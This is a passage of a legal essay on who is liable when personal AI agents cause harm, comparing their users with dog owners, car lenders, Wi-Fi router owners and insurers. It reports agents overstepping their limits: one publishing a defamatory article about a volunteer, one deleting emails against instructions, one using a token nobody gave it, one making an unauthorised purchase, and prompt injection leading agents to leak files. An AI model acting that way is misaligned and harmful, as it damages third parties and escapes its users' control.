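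Someone who never read an article may not count as having published it. Stanford HAI gives the example of an agent that overhears its owner complaining about a coworker and posts lies about the coworker on Twitter. The coworker might blame the owner, who authorised the agent to post, and the owner might blame the manufacturer. MJ Rathbun's user did more than this owner, because he told the agent to run a blog and answer people without consulting him.

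MJ Rathbun's user was in a worse position once he knew about the article. In *Byrne v Deane* (1937), somebody pinned an insulting verse to the wall of an English golf club. The Court of Appeal held that the club's owners had taken part in publishing the verse by leaving it up, although it was not defamatory. MJ Rathbun's user could have deleted the article in seconds. He kept the agent running for another six days and, as The Decoder also noted, did not explain why. The article stayed online even after the agent had apologised for it.

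Suing anyone else would be difficult. American law generally protects websites such as GitHub, which hosted the blog, from liability for what their users post. The agent's user had also switched between models from several providers, so no provider could see everything the agent was doing.

### Watching an agent after launch

Nobody can watch an agent for 59 hours without a break, and anyone who had to would have little reason to run one. But a user can decide in advance which actions need human attention, and publishing an article about a named person is an obvious one. This 1,100-word article would have taken about five minutes to read, and even a quick look would have shown that it attacked a volunteer.

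The agent's user told it to blog so that he could follow its work without receiving messages, but everyone else could read the blog too. He could have kept a private log at no extra cost, and the same text would then have harmed nobody. The log would also have given him a chance, before the agent acted in public again, to notice that it was behaving as if offended.

He removed another safeguard when he told the agent not to ask him. The agent was already reporting comments on its code, and he should at least have looked into them, as a dog owner should when he hears his dog growling at visitors. He could also have checked the SOUL.md file occasionally. The file contained an instruction for the agent to inform its user of any changes, but a user should not rely on that, for the same reasons that written instructions failed Summer Yue and PocketOS.

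How often a reasonable user should check an agent depends on what it can do between checks. An agent that sorts holiday photographs can run for a week unchecked. If an agent writes to strangers, the user should either approve each message or review its activity daily, and respond to complaints much sooner than that. A daily review would not have prevented the attack on Shambaugh, but it would have cut the time the article was online from days to hours.

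The user's one serious precaution was to run the agent on a separate virtual machine with its own accounts. This kept his personal data safe but did not protect Shambaugh, and the separate accounts also made the user harder to find. Precautions that protect the user's own files should count for little when an agent harms someone else.

### Collars for agents

English law requires dogs to be microchipped and, in public places, to wear a collar with the owner's name and address. Weinstock suggests an equivalent for agents, in which a bank's website could block any agent without a tag that identifies its owner, and a shop could let agents browse but not buy. Shambaugh wants rules on identification and traceable ownership, and wants platforms to be obliged to enforce them.

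Shambaugh was too pessimistic when he wrote of "zero traceability". GitHub may have had an email address and connection records for the account, and the model providers may have had payment details. In the United States, he could have sued an unnamed defendant and asked a court to order GitHub to disclose what it had. English courts can make similar orders. The main obstacle is cost, since a volunteer might have to pay lawyers thousands of dollars before learning whether the user could pay damages.

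Shambaugh needed to know whose agent MJ Rathbun was, and a label saying only "AI" would not have helped, since it already openly described itself as an OpenClaw agent. A dog's microchip is a better model than a collar, because its number can be connected to an owner only through the database. A platform could hold the user's identity in the same way and release it when a court orders it to. This would protect people with good reasons to run an agent anonymously, such as a campaigner in a hostile country, but only if the platform and the courts are trustworthy.

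Tags for agents have weaknesses that dog tags do not. Software can copy another agent's tag, and one user can run a hundred agents under a single number or under a hundred false ones. Users also have a reason to hide the tag, because a website can use it to block their agents, as Amazon hoped to do with Perplexity's shopping agent. A tag will therefore work best where it gives access to something, as in Weinstock's bank example, and least well on an open blog.

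A court can end the danger from a dog by ordering its destruction, but an AI agent is hard to eliminate even once it has been traced. The user's account of MJ Rathbun includes the agent's personality file, so anyone could now start an agent with much the same character. Any order would have to cover the user as well as the software, for example by forbidding him to publish the article again through another agent.

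### Should users be strictly liable?

The case for strict liability starts from the risk that remains after a user takes every reasonable precaution. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is adequate if care cannot eliminate the danger to third parties. Dania Durnas of Aikido, whom Shambaugh quotes, writes of OpenClaw that "It's only useful when it's dangerous". If she is right, careful users will still harm people, and negligence law will not compensate those people.

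Strict liability would also make users consider whether to run an agent at all. In 1980 the economist Steven Shavell pointed out that negligence makes people careful but gives them no reason to do less of a risky activity. Suppose a careful user's agent still causes strangers an average of 20 dollars of harm a year and is worth only 10 dollars a year to the user. Under negligence, the user owes nothing and keeps it running. A strictly liable user would have to pay for the harm and so would switch the agent off, leaving the user and the strangers together 10 dollars a year better off.

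*Just Strict Liability*, an article in the Cardozo Law Review, argues on fairness grounds that it is wrong to delegate dealings with other people to inanimate things that are insensitive to care. MJ Rathbun's user fits this description well, since he handed his correspondence with volunteers to software and told it not to bother him.

A negligence rule can also discourage people from finding out about risks. In the discussion of *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, a proposal on an internet forum, one commenter notes that a company that tests its model may create evidence against itself. The knowledge rule for dogs has the same flaw, because it favours the owner who never checks whether the dog is dangerous. The proposal would treat whoever deploys a model as having done whatever the model does, even in criminal law. Another commenter seems right to object that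 an owner might fairly pay for a dog bite but should not be punished as though he had bitten the victim himself.

The *Restatement* reserves strict liability for activities that few people engage in and that pose a high risk of physical harm even when everyone is careful. Personal agents rarely threaten anyone physically, and they are becoming common. *Rethinking Robot Liability* (2026) opposes holding AI across the board to the rule for dynamite users and lion tamers, and Herbosch opposes applying it to people who deploy agents. The known incidents support this position, since a simple precaution would probably have prevented most of the harm in Melbourne, at PocketOS and to Shambaugh. Prompt injection is the best counterexample, because even a careful user cannot rule it out.

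A dog's owner is usually best placed to change its behaviour. An agent's user can limit its tools and instructions, but only the provider can retrain the model. Lior would hold responsible whoever has the most power to monitor and direct the agent, and expects this to be the developer at first and more often the user as agents spread. *Acting with AI* (2026) similarly separates cases in which a person uses AI as a tool or plans with it from those in which the system drifts away on its own, and connects drift partly with strict liability for defective products. *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a draft bill from Representative Lori Trahan would make developers pay for harm even if they had taken reasonable care.

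Private users could seldom pay large awards anyway. The forum proposal's author agreed that individuals deserve more leniency. A commenter predicted that people would set up a company to own each agent. Strict liability would then fall mainly on people who had not thought to set one up.

Maryland's rule for dogs is a better starting point. Applying it to agents, a court could presume that the user was careless and let the user prove otherwise with the agent's records, which the injured person usually cannot see. MJ Rathbun's user would have had trouble rebutting that presumption, while someone who had approved every message to a stranger would not. Abungu (2026), writing in the Journal of Tort Law, would also make it easier for claimants to establish a duty of care, but would still have courts examine the facts closely when they consider breach and causation. Together, these changes would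 remove much of the unfairness to victims without making careful users pay for everything. Strict liability could still be reasonable for a few clearly defined harms, such as an agent taking a stranger's money, especially if users had to insure against them as drivers do.

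## Car owners: lending, licensing and compulsory insurance

A car owner who lends out the keys takes a risk with other people's safety, much like a user who gives an agent a password. American law can make the owner pay for a borrower's crash in four ways. Negligent entrustment depends on what the owner knew about the driver. The other three, owner-consent statutes, the family purpose doctrine and a rule unique to Florida, can make an owner pay even if they chose the driver carefully.

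### Lending to an unfit driver

In negligent entrustment, the owner's mistake is to trust the wrong person. Section 390 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* applies to anyone who supplies a thing to a person they know, or have reason to know, is likely to use it dangerously because of youth, inexperience or something else. The Kansas Supreme Court's *Martell v. Driscoll* (2013) lists four elements: the owner handed the thing over, the borrower was unfit to use it, the owner knew or had reason to know this, and the unfitness caused the harm. Leroy Driscoll had allegedly let Travis Driscoll use his car despite knowing about his suspended licence, drink-driving record and almost daily drinking. Travis failed to give way at a junction and was seriously injured, and the court allowed him to sue Leroy even though he was the borrower.

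According to the official comments on section 390, an owner cannot assume that a borrower will behave if the borrower belongs to a notoriously incompetent group, lacks the necessary training or has misused such things before. Past misuse is the easiest to apply to an agent. If a user's agent has deleted emails against instructions and the user then gives it the password to a client's mailbox, the user has the kind of knowledge that section 390 requires. It is harder to call agents incompetent as a group, because the same model may write excellent software and misread a shopping list.

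A user is less to blame for an agent's first mistake than for a repeat of it. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) describes how Operator, an early OpenAI agent, spent $31.43 of Washington Post reporter Geoffrey Fowler's money on eggs. Fowler had logged it in to his grocery account but had not authorised a purchase, and OpenAI had built in safeguards against buying things without permission, so he had little reason to distrust the agent. After that purchase, he would have had much less excuse for giving it a friend's payment card, because he knew the safeguards could fail.

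Owners may also have to ask questions before they lend. In a New Jersey case, a company lent its forklift without asking whether the driver was qualified, and the driver chased a man with it, hit the man's shoulder and ran over his foot. The trial judge found that the company had no duty to ask, but in 2023 an appeal court held that this was wrong. A user can take a few minutes to check whether an agent's software, running the same model, has caused trouble for people who gave it the same kind of access. The user should check again from time to time because an agent, unlike a borrower who returns the car key, can keep using a password until somebody changes it.

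South Carolina's highest court refused to adopt section 390 in *Gadson v. ECO Services*, according to the legal guide *Elements Defined*. Where the section applies, it fits best when one person supplies an AI agent to another. *Vince v. Wilson*, a Vermont decision, cites a Maryland case that held a father liable after he paid for a car for a son he knew was an irresponsible driver. Someone would be in a similar position if they installed OpenClaw for a relative who can't use a command line, despite the maintainer's warning about such people.

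### Owners who chose the driver carefully

Under section 388 of New York's Vehicle and Traffic Law, a car's owner is liable for injuries and property damage caused by the negligence of anyone driving it with the owner's permission, express or implied. This applies even if the owner had no reason to distrust the driver. California has a similar statute but caps the amount the owner must pay. A similar statute for AI agents would make users liable for any harm an agent caused with a password they had given it, even if they had chosen the agent carefully.

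Much would then depend on what counts as permission. Courts in some states excuse an owner whose borrower went far beyond the agreed use, and Fowler could say that he let Operator look at groceries but not buy them. But if that excuse worked for agents, any user could escape liability by instructing the agent not to cause harm. It would be fairer to treat permission as covering everything the credential allows, since the user, unlike a stranger, can usually find out what that is.

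PocketOS's agent used a token that nobody had given it, which is closer to stealing a car than borrowing one. Owners can still be liable for making theft easy. In *Ross v. Hartman* (1943), a driver broke a local ordinance in Washington, D.C., by leaving a truck with the key in the ignition, and a thief took it and ran somebody over. A federal appeals court held the truck's owner liable. In *Topp v London Country Bus* (1993), a thief took a bus from a lay-by and killed a cyclist, but the English Court of Appeal held that the bus company was not liable. Leaving a token in a file that an agent can open is like leaving the key in the ignition, but the user gave the agent access and can foresee that it will use the token more easily than a vehicle owner can foresee a theft.

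Under the family purpose doctrine, a head of household who keeps a car for the family's use is liable for the negligence of a relative who drives it with permission. A minority of states, including Georgia and Tennessee, apply the doctrine. The House of Lords refused to create a similar rule for England in *Morgans v Launchbury* (1973). A friend of the owner's husband had crashed the car, and the court held that the owner would have been liable only if the friend had been driving on her behalf.

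The American doctrine would suit an agent that a whole household shares. Suppose a mother pays for an agent and connects it to the family's email and payment card, and her teenage son tells it to get concert tickets by any means it can. She would be liable for his carelessness even if she didn't know what he had typed, because she provided the agent for errands like this. The doctrine is unnecessary for small firms, which are already liable for their employees' carelessness at work.

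In *Southern Cotton Oil Co. v. Anderson* (1920), the Florida Supreme Court held car owners liable for the negligence of anyone who drives their car with their knowledge or consent, because a car on a public road is a "dangerous instrumentality". The court accepted that a car in a garage is almost harmless, but cited figures showing that cars had killed five people in Chicago in 1905 and 420 in 1919. According to *The Dangerous Instrumentality Doctrine* (1952), an article in the Florida Law Review, no other state's courts had taken this approach.

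In *Aurbach v. Gallina* (2000), the Florida Supreme Court described the rule as strict vicarious liability, and the court has since applied the rule to a farm tractor. The state legislature has capped what private owners must pay. A 2005 federal law protects car rental companies from this kind of liability unless they were careless themselves. Firms that rent out servers for agents would probably ask for the same protection.

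An agent with no credentials is like a car in a garage, and it becomes dangerous when its user connects it to accounts. But the Florida judges had coroners' figures showing how dangerous cars were, and nobody has comparable figures for personal agents. The rules for car owners, like those for dog owners, mainly cover injury and property damage, so they would not help most of the known victims of agents.

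Consent statutes, the family purpose doctrine and Florida's rule also require the driver to have been negligent, so a court applying them to an AI agent would have to compare the agent's conduct with that of a careful person. These rules are most useful when the driver has no money, and the 1952 article mentions courts stretching ordinary principles to help people hit by a penniless driver in a parent's car. Someone harmed by an AI agent cannot sue the agent, which strengthens the case for making the user pay, at least where the provider is not at fault.

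### Learner drivers and first-time users

In *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), Mr Nettleship agreed to teach a friend, Mrs Weston, to drive, after checking that the insurance covered him. During her third lesson she failed to straighten up after a left turn and hit a lamp post, and the crash broke his kneecap. The English Court of Appeal held her to the standard of a competent and experienced driver. Lord Denning said a learner's "incompetent best is not good enough". Nettleship recovered only half his damages because he shared control of the car.

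A first-time agent user would get no allowance for inexperience on this reasoning. Lord Justice Megaw thought a standard that varied with experience would be unworkable, since courts would have to measure each driver's inexperience. A judge in an agent case would have the same difficulty working out how much experience a user had with OpenClaw.

The best argument for leniency toward beginners with agents is that Denning relied openly on compulsory insurance when he held Mrs Weston, a learner driver, to the ordinary standard. Her insurer paid for her mistake, whereas a beginner with an agent may have to pay out of savings. But in *Imbree v McNeilly* (2008), Australia's High Court held an unlicensed sixteen-year-old to the same standard, and most of the judges did not base their decision on insurance. Long before motor insurance existed, the court also made no allowance for Menlove's poor judgment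 about his haystack.

No test defines competence for agent users as the driving test does for drivers, so a court would have to decide what a competent user knows. At a minimum, a competent user should know which accounts the agent can reach, which of its actions are irreversible and how to stop it.

The law makes some allowance for learner drivers by restricting what they can do. In Britain they must display L-plates and drive with someone who has held a full licence for at least three years. New agent users can voluntarily adopt similar restrictions. They can start with copies of files or an account that holds nothing valuable, so that being careful enough takes less skill, and ask a more experienced friend to check the settings.

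### Automated driving in Britain

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 will remove much of the responsibility from the person in the driver's seat. The government can authorise a vehicle only if it can drive itself safely and legally in specified places and conditions, with nobody watching the road. A company of good repute and sound finances must take responsibility for keeping the vehicle to that standard. While the system is driving, the person in the seat is a "user-in-charge" and commits no offence if, for example, the car jumps a red light.

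According to the Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025), that person must still be awake, sober and licensed, but may use the car's built-in screen instead of watching the road. If the car asks them to take over, they become responsible for the driving when the time allowed runs out. International rules for lane-keeping systems set that time at ten seconds or more, and require the car to stop safely if nobody responds. An agent should likewise do nothing irreversible when its user doesn't answer a question.

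The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 gives the user-in-charge immunity only from criminal offences, so it does not stop an injured person from claiming compensation. The user-in-charge remains responsible for unpaid tolls and for where they leave the car parked. They lose the immunity if they tamper with the equipment so that the system operates where it is not authorised. They commit an offence if they switch the system on when it would be obvious to a competent and careful user that the car is in a dangerous state.

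Nobody had this protection by early December 2026. The parts of the Act on authorisation and users-in-charge were still not in force in June, and the government cannot authorise any vehicle until Parliament approves a statement of safety principles. Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime* (2026) reports that consultation on a draft ran until 9 September. In 2025 the Department for Transport said it expected the full Act to take effect from the second half of 2027.

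A permit scheme for driverless passenger services came into force in May 2026. But Uber and Wayve launched their self-driving service in London on 3 September under older taxi rules, so a licensed driver sits in every car and stays legally responsible (Popa, 2026, *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*).

### Could approved software protect agent users?

A legislature could offer a similar arrangement to people who run approved agent software. Each approval would cover a specific version, model, and set of tasks and accounts. Within those limits, users would not be at fault for what the agent did, provided that they answered its requests for help, installed updates, left its safeguards alone and did not add unapproved skills, which would be like tampering with the car.

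OpenClaw would be hard to approve because its users can change so much of it and its foundation might struggle to show it could pay for any harm.

Testing would also be difficult, because results from one setting may not hold in another. In *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026), the London Assembly Transport Committee was not convinced that safety results from American cities would hold on London's complex roads. An agent can visit almost any website, and Summer Yue's experience shows that even moving from a small inbox to a large one can expose a new fault.

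Protecting users from liability would be unfair to victims if nobody else had to compensate them. Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 avoids this by requiring the insurer to compensate victims first when an insured car causes an accident while driving itself. The insurer can then recover the money from whoever was at fault, such as the manufacturer. It may refuse to pay policyholders for their own injuries if they skipped a software update they knew, or should have known, was safety-critical.

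Users could get a more limited form of protection without official approval of each product. Rachum-Twaig's *Whose Robot Is It Anyway?* proposes set precautions for designers, operators and end-users of AI systems, including monitoring, an emergency brake and continuing updates. The law would presume negligence unless the defendant had taken these precautions, in which case the claimant would have to prove it in the usual way. This suits private users because they would know in advance what to do. Haykel also discusses giving companies immunity in return for outside audits and disclosure. Few households could pay for an audit, so this would mostly help providers.

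Honest marketing would help too. From 7 January 2027, companies must not describe a car to British consumers as "self-driving" or "autonomous" unless it has official approval, as Simmons & Simmons explain. Agent providers face no equivalent restriction.

### What licences, inspections and insurance add

Negligence law usually takes effect only after damage has occurred and somebody has sued. A driving test keeps some incompetent people off the road before they hurt anyone, and Britain's annual MOT inspection of older cars can find worn brakes before they fail. Courts can also disqualify a dangerous driver who has not injured anybody. Neither Britain nor any American state appears to require a private person to pass a test, have their software inspected or buy insurance before running an AI agent.

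Compulsory insurance is meant to cover the harm done by careless people who have no money to pay for it. In *Monk v Warbey* (1935), an English owner lent his car to an uninsured friend, and people were injured in a crash. The Court of Appeal made the owner compensate them because he had broken the law by letting an uninsured person drive. British motor insurers fund the Motor Insurers' Bureau, which pays victims of uninsured and untraced drivers. Scott Shambaugh had no such fund to claim from when an anonymous user's agent attacked his reputation.

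Rachum-Twaig doubts that compulsory no-fault insurance would work for AI, because insurers would struggle to estimate the risk and set premiums, and because AI systems operate across borders. Insurers may get better at estimating the risk as they collect claims, but they would also learn this from a voluntary market, without households being forced to pay premiums based on guesses.

Car regulation can also help to settle disputes by preserving evidence. The British government is considering a rule that would require companies to keep certain data from automated vehicles for 39 months. That covers the three years people normally have to bring an injury claim, plus three months to retrieve the data. Agent users would be wise to keep their transcripts for longer, since English law allows six years for most negligence claims over money or property.

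### Insurance for agents in 2026

Losses caused by agents can fall under different types of insurance policy. Li puts leaked credentials under cyber insurance, and a settlement offer that an agent sends to the wrong person under professional liability insurance. Many small firms have only general liability insurance, which covers injury, property damage and some harm to reputation. The standard American wording excludes electronic data from its definition of tangible property, so such a policy would probably not have paid PocketOS's customers for their missing records.

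Some insurers are now explicitly excluding AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm arising from generative AI. With the broadest of these in a florist's policy, the insurer would not have to pay if the florist's agent defamed a customer. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a wider exclusion for professional liability and some other policies, which applies to almost any use of AI. Because insurers can choose whether to use these clauses, similar firms may have very different cover. Owners should ask their insurer, preferably in writing, whether an agent is covered before they connect it to clients' accounts.

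Home insurance is unlikely to cover most losses caused by AI agents. The liability section of a standard American homeowner's policy covers bodily injury and damage to tangible property, and generally excludes business activities. British home policies are broadly similar. A home policy might pay if an agent turned off the heating in winter and a burst pipe flooded the flat below. It would not normally pay for a stranger's deleted files or lost booking, and in the United States cover for defamation is usually an optional extra. Personal cyber insurance mainly covers the policyholder's own losses.

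Most insurance designed for AI is sold to companies. Armilla, working with insurers at Lloyd's of London, began selling cover for AI failures in 2025. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which launched the same year, combines insurance for AI agents with audits against its own safety standard. Firms have a reason to accept this private form of inspection if their customers demand proof of insurance.

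Selling a separate policy to every household would be expensive for the amount of risk involved. Suppose that one personal agent in 1,000 causes a stranger a loss of 5,000 dollars each year. The expected loss per agent is then

0.001 × 5,000 = 5 dollars,

which is probably less than an insurer would spend on issuing the policy. A provider could buy cover for all its subscribers at once and add a few dollars to the price. OpenClaw is free and has no subscription to add it to, so its users would need an extension to their home insurance or enough savings to pay for the damage themselves.

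## Home Wi-Fi: what courts have required of people with a poorly secured router

A stranger within range of a poorly secured home router can use its connection to break the law, and any investigation will lead first to the router's owner. Music and film companies have sued owners after strangers shared copyrighted files, so judges had to decide what an ordinary person must do to stop strangers from using a networked device against other people. German courts required a decent password, while an American court found no duty to secure the network at all.

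### The German ruling of 2010

In September 2006 somebody used a German man's Wi-Fi to offer a song, "Sommer unseres Lebens", on a file-sharing network. He was on holiday, and nobody could enter the room where he had left the router running, according to lg2g.info's *Wi-Fi Liability* (2010). The company that marketed the song traced the connection to him and sued for damages, an injunction and the cost of its lawyer's warning letter.

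Germany's Federal Court of Justice, the Bundesgerichtshof (BGH), decided the case (I ZR 121/08) on 12 May 2010. The judges presumed that the holder of an internet connection is responsible for infringements committed through it, but accepted that the owner's holiday rebutted this presumption (Schweda 2010, *BGH Finds WLAN Operator Liable*). He had neither shared the song nor deliberately helped anyone else share it, so he owed no damages.

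They still held him liable as a *Störer*, literally a disturber. In German law, this is someone who willingly contributes to infringing another person's right, without being the infringer or an accomplice, and who neglects a reasonable duty to prevent it. The injured person can obtain an injunction and recover the cost of a justified warning letter, but not damages.

The judges expected even a private person to check that outsiders could not misuse the network. The router's owner did not have to keep up with the latest technology, only to use the protection customary for private households when he bought the router. Its encryption was good enough for 2006, but he had never replaced the manufacturer's password with his own, a step the court considered part of the minimum standard for home computing at the time. A safe password costs nothing (lg2g.info). The duty began as soon as he switched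 the router on, so he could not wait for a first complaint before securing it.

The financial consequences were small. A 100-euro cap on what a claimant could recover for a warning letter in minor cases came too late to apply to this one. AP's *German court orders wireless passwords for all* (2010) misreported the cap as a fine of up to 100 euros for owners. In December 2010 the Frankfurt appeal court valued the claim for an injunction at 2,500 euros, according to Telemedicus' *Haftung von Wikipedia bei Verdachtsberichterstattung*, a collection of German rulings. On the lawyers' fee scale of the time, a warning letter for a claim of that size cost about 230 euros. However, German courts can impose fines of up to 250,000 euros if somebody disobeys an injunction.

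A similar order could be useful against the user of an AI agent, since the claimant would not have to prove a financial loss. But this kind of liability protects only rights that hold against everyone, such as property, copyright and the right to protect one's reputation. In Germany, Scott Shambaugh could probably have obtained an order against the user whose agent attacked his reputation. The gym member in Melbourne could not have, because a place on a waiting list is not a right of that kind.

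### When a factory password is good enough

Six years later, the BGH decided a very similar case in the owner's favour (I ZR 220/15, 24 November 2016). In late 2012 an unknown person had used a woman's Wi-Fi to share the film *The Expendables 2*. She too had kept the factory password, a sixteen-digit number. The law firm Greenberg Traurig (2017) reports that the judges held she had done enough, because the manufacturer had given her router a unique password and the encryption met the market standard when she bought the router.

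Trying all ten quadrillion sixteen-digit numbers at a million guesses a second would take about 317 years. But if a manufacturer uses the same number for every router, anyone who owns one knows the password to all the others. A factory password unique to one router can therefore be as safe as one the owner invents, and is probably safer than most. If the 2010 router's password was also unique to it, the court had in effect relaxed its rule.

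The woman's router model had a security flaw that became public only in 2014. She could not have known about it in 2012, so it made no difference to her case.

After these rulings, whether an owner had been careless could depend on how the manufacturer had set the router's password. An owner who left the password unchanged would be at fault if the manufacturer had used the same one on other routers, but not if it was unique to that router. Owners still had to check which kind they had. An agent's user could likewise rely on safe default settings, but would have to check that they were safe.

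Legislators have since put more of this duty on manufacturers. Since 2020, California has required that connected devices with a preset password either have a unique one or make the owner choose a new one before first use. Britain banned shared default passwords on consumer devices in April 2024. In a German survey that January, Bitkom's *Nur jeder zehnte Haushalt ändert das Standardpasswort* (2024) found that 97 percent of households protected their Wi-Fi with a password but only 9 percent had set their own. Bitkom, a trade association for the digital industry, thought households should be more cautious. But households with a unique factory password are reasonably well protected without doing anything.

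An owner who turns off a safe default loses the legal protection it gave. Someone who removes the Wi-Fi password so that guests don't have to type it cannot rely on the 2016 ruling. The user whose agent attacked Shambaugh made much the same choice when he told it to respond without asking him first.

### Shops, hotspots and the 2017 statute

Businesses that offered open Wi-Fi were a harder problem because they wanted strangers to use it. Tobias McFadden sold and leased lighting and sound systems in Germany and gave the public free Wi-Fi to attract customers. In 2010 somebody used it to share a song, and McFadden's dispute with Sony Music reached the EU's Court of Justice.

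EU law exempts a "mere conduit", a service that only carries other people's data. *Judgment on the case Tobias Mc. Fadden v. Sony Music Entertainment GmbH* (Valais, 2016) reports that the court held in September 2016 that McFadden qualified and owed Sony no compensation. But a national court could order him to set a password and make users reveal their identity before receiving it. It could not make him monitor everything his customers sent.

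The court's adviser, Advocate General Szpunar, had argued against requiring passwords from businesses that offer Wi-Fi only as a sideline. Jones Day's *EU Court Says Public WiFi Providers May Be Required to Use Password* (2016) reports that he thought a password would be ineffective on its own and too much work to administer. He had a point, since a password displayed to everyone in a café keeps nobody out. The identity check makes the password useful by making it possible to find the person responsible.

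German politicians worried that the risk of liability was discouraging people from offering Wi-Fi. In a bill published by the Bundestag in November 2015, the government predicted that legal certainty would make Wi-Fi more widely available. That reform left doubt about injunctions, and a further amendment took effect on 13 October 2017. Under the amendment, people who merely provide internet access are not liable for damages, injunctions or legal costs when a user breaks the law. A copyright owner can instead ask for an order to block access to particular information, if there is no other remedy and the order is proportionate. A 2024 statute replaced the amended act but kept this blocking order.

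The BGH applied the new rules in *Dead Island* (2018). The defendant ran five open Wi-Fi hotspots and two exit points for Tor, a network that hides its users' identity. In January 2013 somebody used his connection to share a computer game. The judges held that he still owed 651.80 euros for a warning letter under the old law, but they set aside the injunction against him and sent the case back so that the game's owner could ask for a blocking order. Such an order might require him to set a password, register users or, in an extreme case, close the connection.

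Private owners therefore no longer risk liability as intermediaries, according to MediaWrites, a law firm's blog, although it remains unclear what precautions a court might order. German lawmakers accepted some unpunished file-sharing because they judged open Wi-Fi useful enough to the public, not because they thought securing a router was too much trouble. Anyone seeking similar protection for agent users would need to show that the public benefits from agents with few safeguards, which is harder to argue.

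*Dead Island*'s discussion of the old law is still useful for thinking about agents. The defendant had told the people using his hotspots that illegal use was unwelcome, and the BGH held that this was not enough. His notice, like Summer Yue's instruction to her agent, worked only if it was followed.

To avoid burdening businesses that offered Wi-Fi, the old law required them to secure it only after someone had reported an infringement. The defendant had received warning letters in 2011, but about works other than this game. The BGH held that those letters were enough, because a password deters every kind of illegal file-sharing.

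This reasoning would help courts decide how broadly to describe a danger, which was difficult in the gym and dog cases. A court could ask whether the precaution that the first incident called for would also have prevented the second. Suppose a bookkeeper's agent deletes a client's invoices and, a month later, another client's calendar. The bookkeeper could hardly claim to have had no warning about calendars, because taking away the agent's permission to delete would have protected both clients. The first incident would be a much weaker warning that the agent might defame somebody.

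### The American ruling: no duty to control strangers

In *AF Holdings LLC v. Doe et al* (2012), a video company sued Josh Hatfield in the US District Court for the Northern District of California. It alleged that his failure to secure his home internet connection had allowed an unknown person to download and copy one of its videos. Because it did not allege that Hatfield knew about the copying, it sued him only for negligence.

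Judge Phyllis Hamilton dismissed the claim without letting the company amend it. Her main reason was that American law requires anyone who creates a risk to take ordinary care, but someone who merely fails to protect others from a risk owes a duty only if there is a special relationship, such as that between a school and its pupils. Hatfield had no relationship with the company, and Hamilton did not regard leaving a network unsecured as creating a risk.

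She took this distinction from *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), in which the California Supreme Court reached the opposite result. A Los Angeles radio station offered a cash prize to the first listener to reach a disc jockey who was driving around the area. Two teenagers raced each other to find him, and one of them forced another car off the road, killing its driver. The court held the station liable because its contest had created the risk, even though the teenagers chose how to drive.

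Hamilton's second reason was that federal copyright law displaces state negligence claims that protect the same rights. That reasoning would not help someone whose agent had deleted a stranger's files. She also thought Hatfield appeared to qualify for the federal immunity that protects internet services from liability for other people's content, but she did not need to decide that question.

EFF noted that Judge Kaplan in New York had reached the same conclusions in July 2012. These are trial court rulings, but the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, took a similar view of copyright law in *Cobbler Nevada v. Gonzales* (2018). It held that a subscriber who had merely failed to police his internet connection was not liable for someone else's infringement.

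English law would probably lead to the same result. Bohm (2012), in *Wifi security non-feasance (no liability)*, a mailing-list message, expected an English court to reject the negligence claim for the same reason as Hamilton. In *Smith v Littlewoods* (1987), a Scottish case, vandals broke into an empty cinema and started a fire that damaged neighbouring buildings. The House of Lords held that the owners were not liable, because they had no reason to expect this and the law imposes no general duty to stop strangers from doing harm.

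People in charge of others can have a duty to take reasonable care to stop them from harming third parties. In *Home Office v Dorset Yacht* (1970), officers supervising young offenders on an island allegedly went to bed and left them unwatched. Several boys escaped on one yacht and damaged another. The House of Lords held that the officers could owe the damaged yacht's owner a duty of care because they had control over the boys.

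Neither the German nor the American court made a router's owner pay damages for a stranger's infringement. The courts disagreed about whether the law could require the owner to set a password, and about who should pay for the letter asking the owner to do so.

### Household practice and the date of purchase

The German standard is attractive for agents because it expects private people to take only precautions that are customary and reasonable in a home. Households have few settled habits with agents yet, and most early users may give them every permission. Even if that became customary, it would not set the legal standard, because the German test also requires precautions to be reasonable. Judge Hand similarly refused to let common practice decide whether tugs needed radios.

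Fixing the standard at the time of purchase suits agents less well than routers. The BGH wanted to spare private people the cost of replacing a working router whenever encryption improved. Updating an agent usually costs nothing, and an agent may change considerably after installation, when the provider replaces the model or the user adds skills.

A better date would be when the user last gave the agent more access. Suppose someone installs an agent in January to read a calendar and connects it to a client's bank account in September. Before connecting it, the user should consider the agent's risks known by September. Once a warning and a free fix are available, having installed the agent long ago is a poor excuse for ignoring them.

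### A stranger on the network and an agent with a task

A stranger who misuses a router acts for his own purposes, usually without the owner's knowledge, whereas an agent acts at its user's request, with credentials the user supplied. In American terms, the user has done something that creates a risk, so Hamilton's main reason for dismissing the claim against Hatfield would not apply. Asking an agent to get a place in a full gym class is more like running the radio contest in *Weirum* than leaving a router unsecured, because the request sets the agent looking for ways to get the place. The claimant would still have to overcome the limits on recovering pure economic loss.

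Being on holiday would not help an agent's user either. The German router owner avoided damages because the holiday showed that someone else had shared the song. If an agent sends a defamatory email while its user is away, the user's absence shows only that nobody was watching the agent.

The EU's exemption for mere conduits is also unlikely to protect users of AI agents. It applies only to someone who does not start a transmission, choose who receives it, or select or change its content. An agent that writes emails for its user does all of these things.

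People given the Wi-Fi password by the router's owner are a closer comparison, since an agent's user also gives it access on purpose. In May 2016 the BGH held that owners generally need not warn adult guests against illegal file-sharing unless there are concrete signs that they plan it, according to JD Supra. In its 2012 *Morpheus* ruling, the court held that the parents of a thirteen-year-old had done enough by forbidding him to share files, because he normally obeyed their rules. Neither decision helps an agent's user very much. Unlike an adult guest, an agent cannot be sued for its own wrongs, and forbidding it to do something is a weaker precaution, as Yue found, than forbidding an obedient child.

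The comparison with a router works best when an outsider takes control of the agent. If someone leaves an agent's control panel open to the internet without a password, a stranger can use it as he would open Wi-Fi, but he may also get into the owner's email and bank account. Prompt injection is similar, since a stranger's text can make the agent send him a client's files. An American user could argue, like Hatfield, that the stranger caused the harm. But Hatfield's router held nothing that belonged to AF Holdings, whereas this user had given the agent access to the client's files and let it read messages from strangers.

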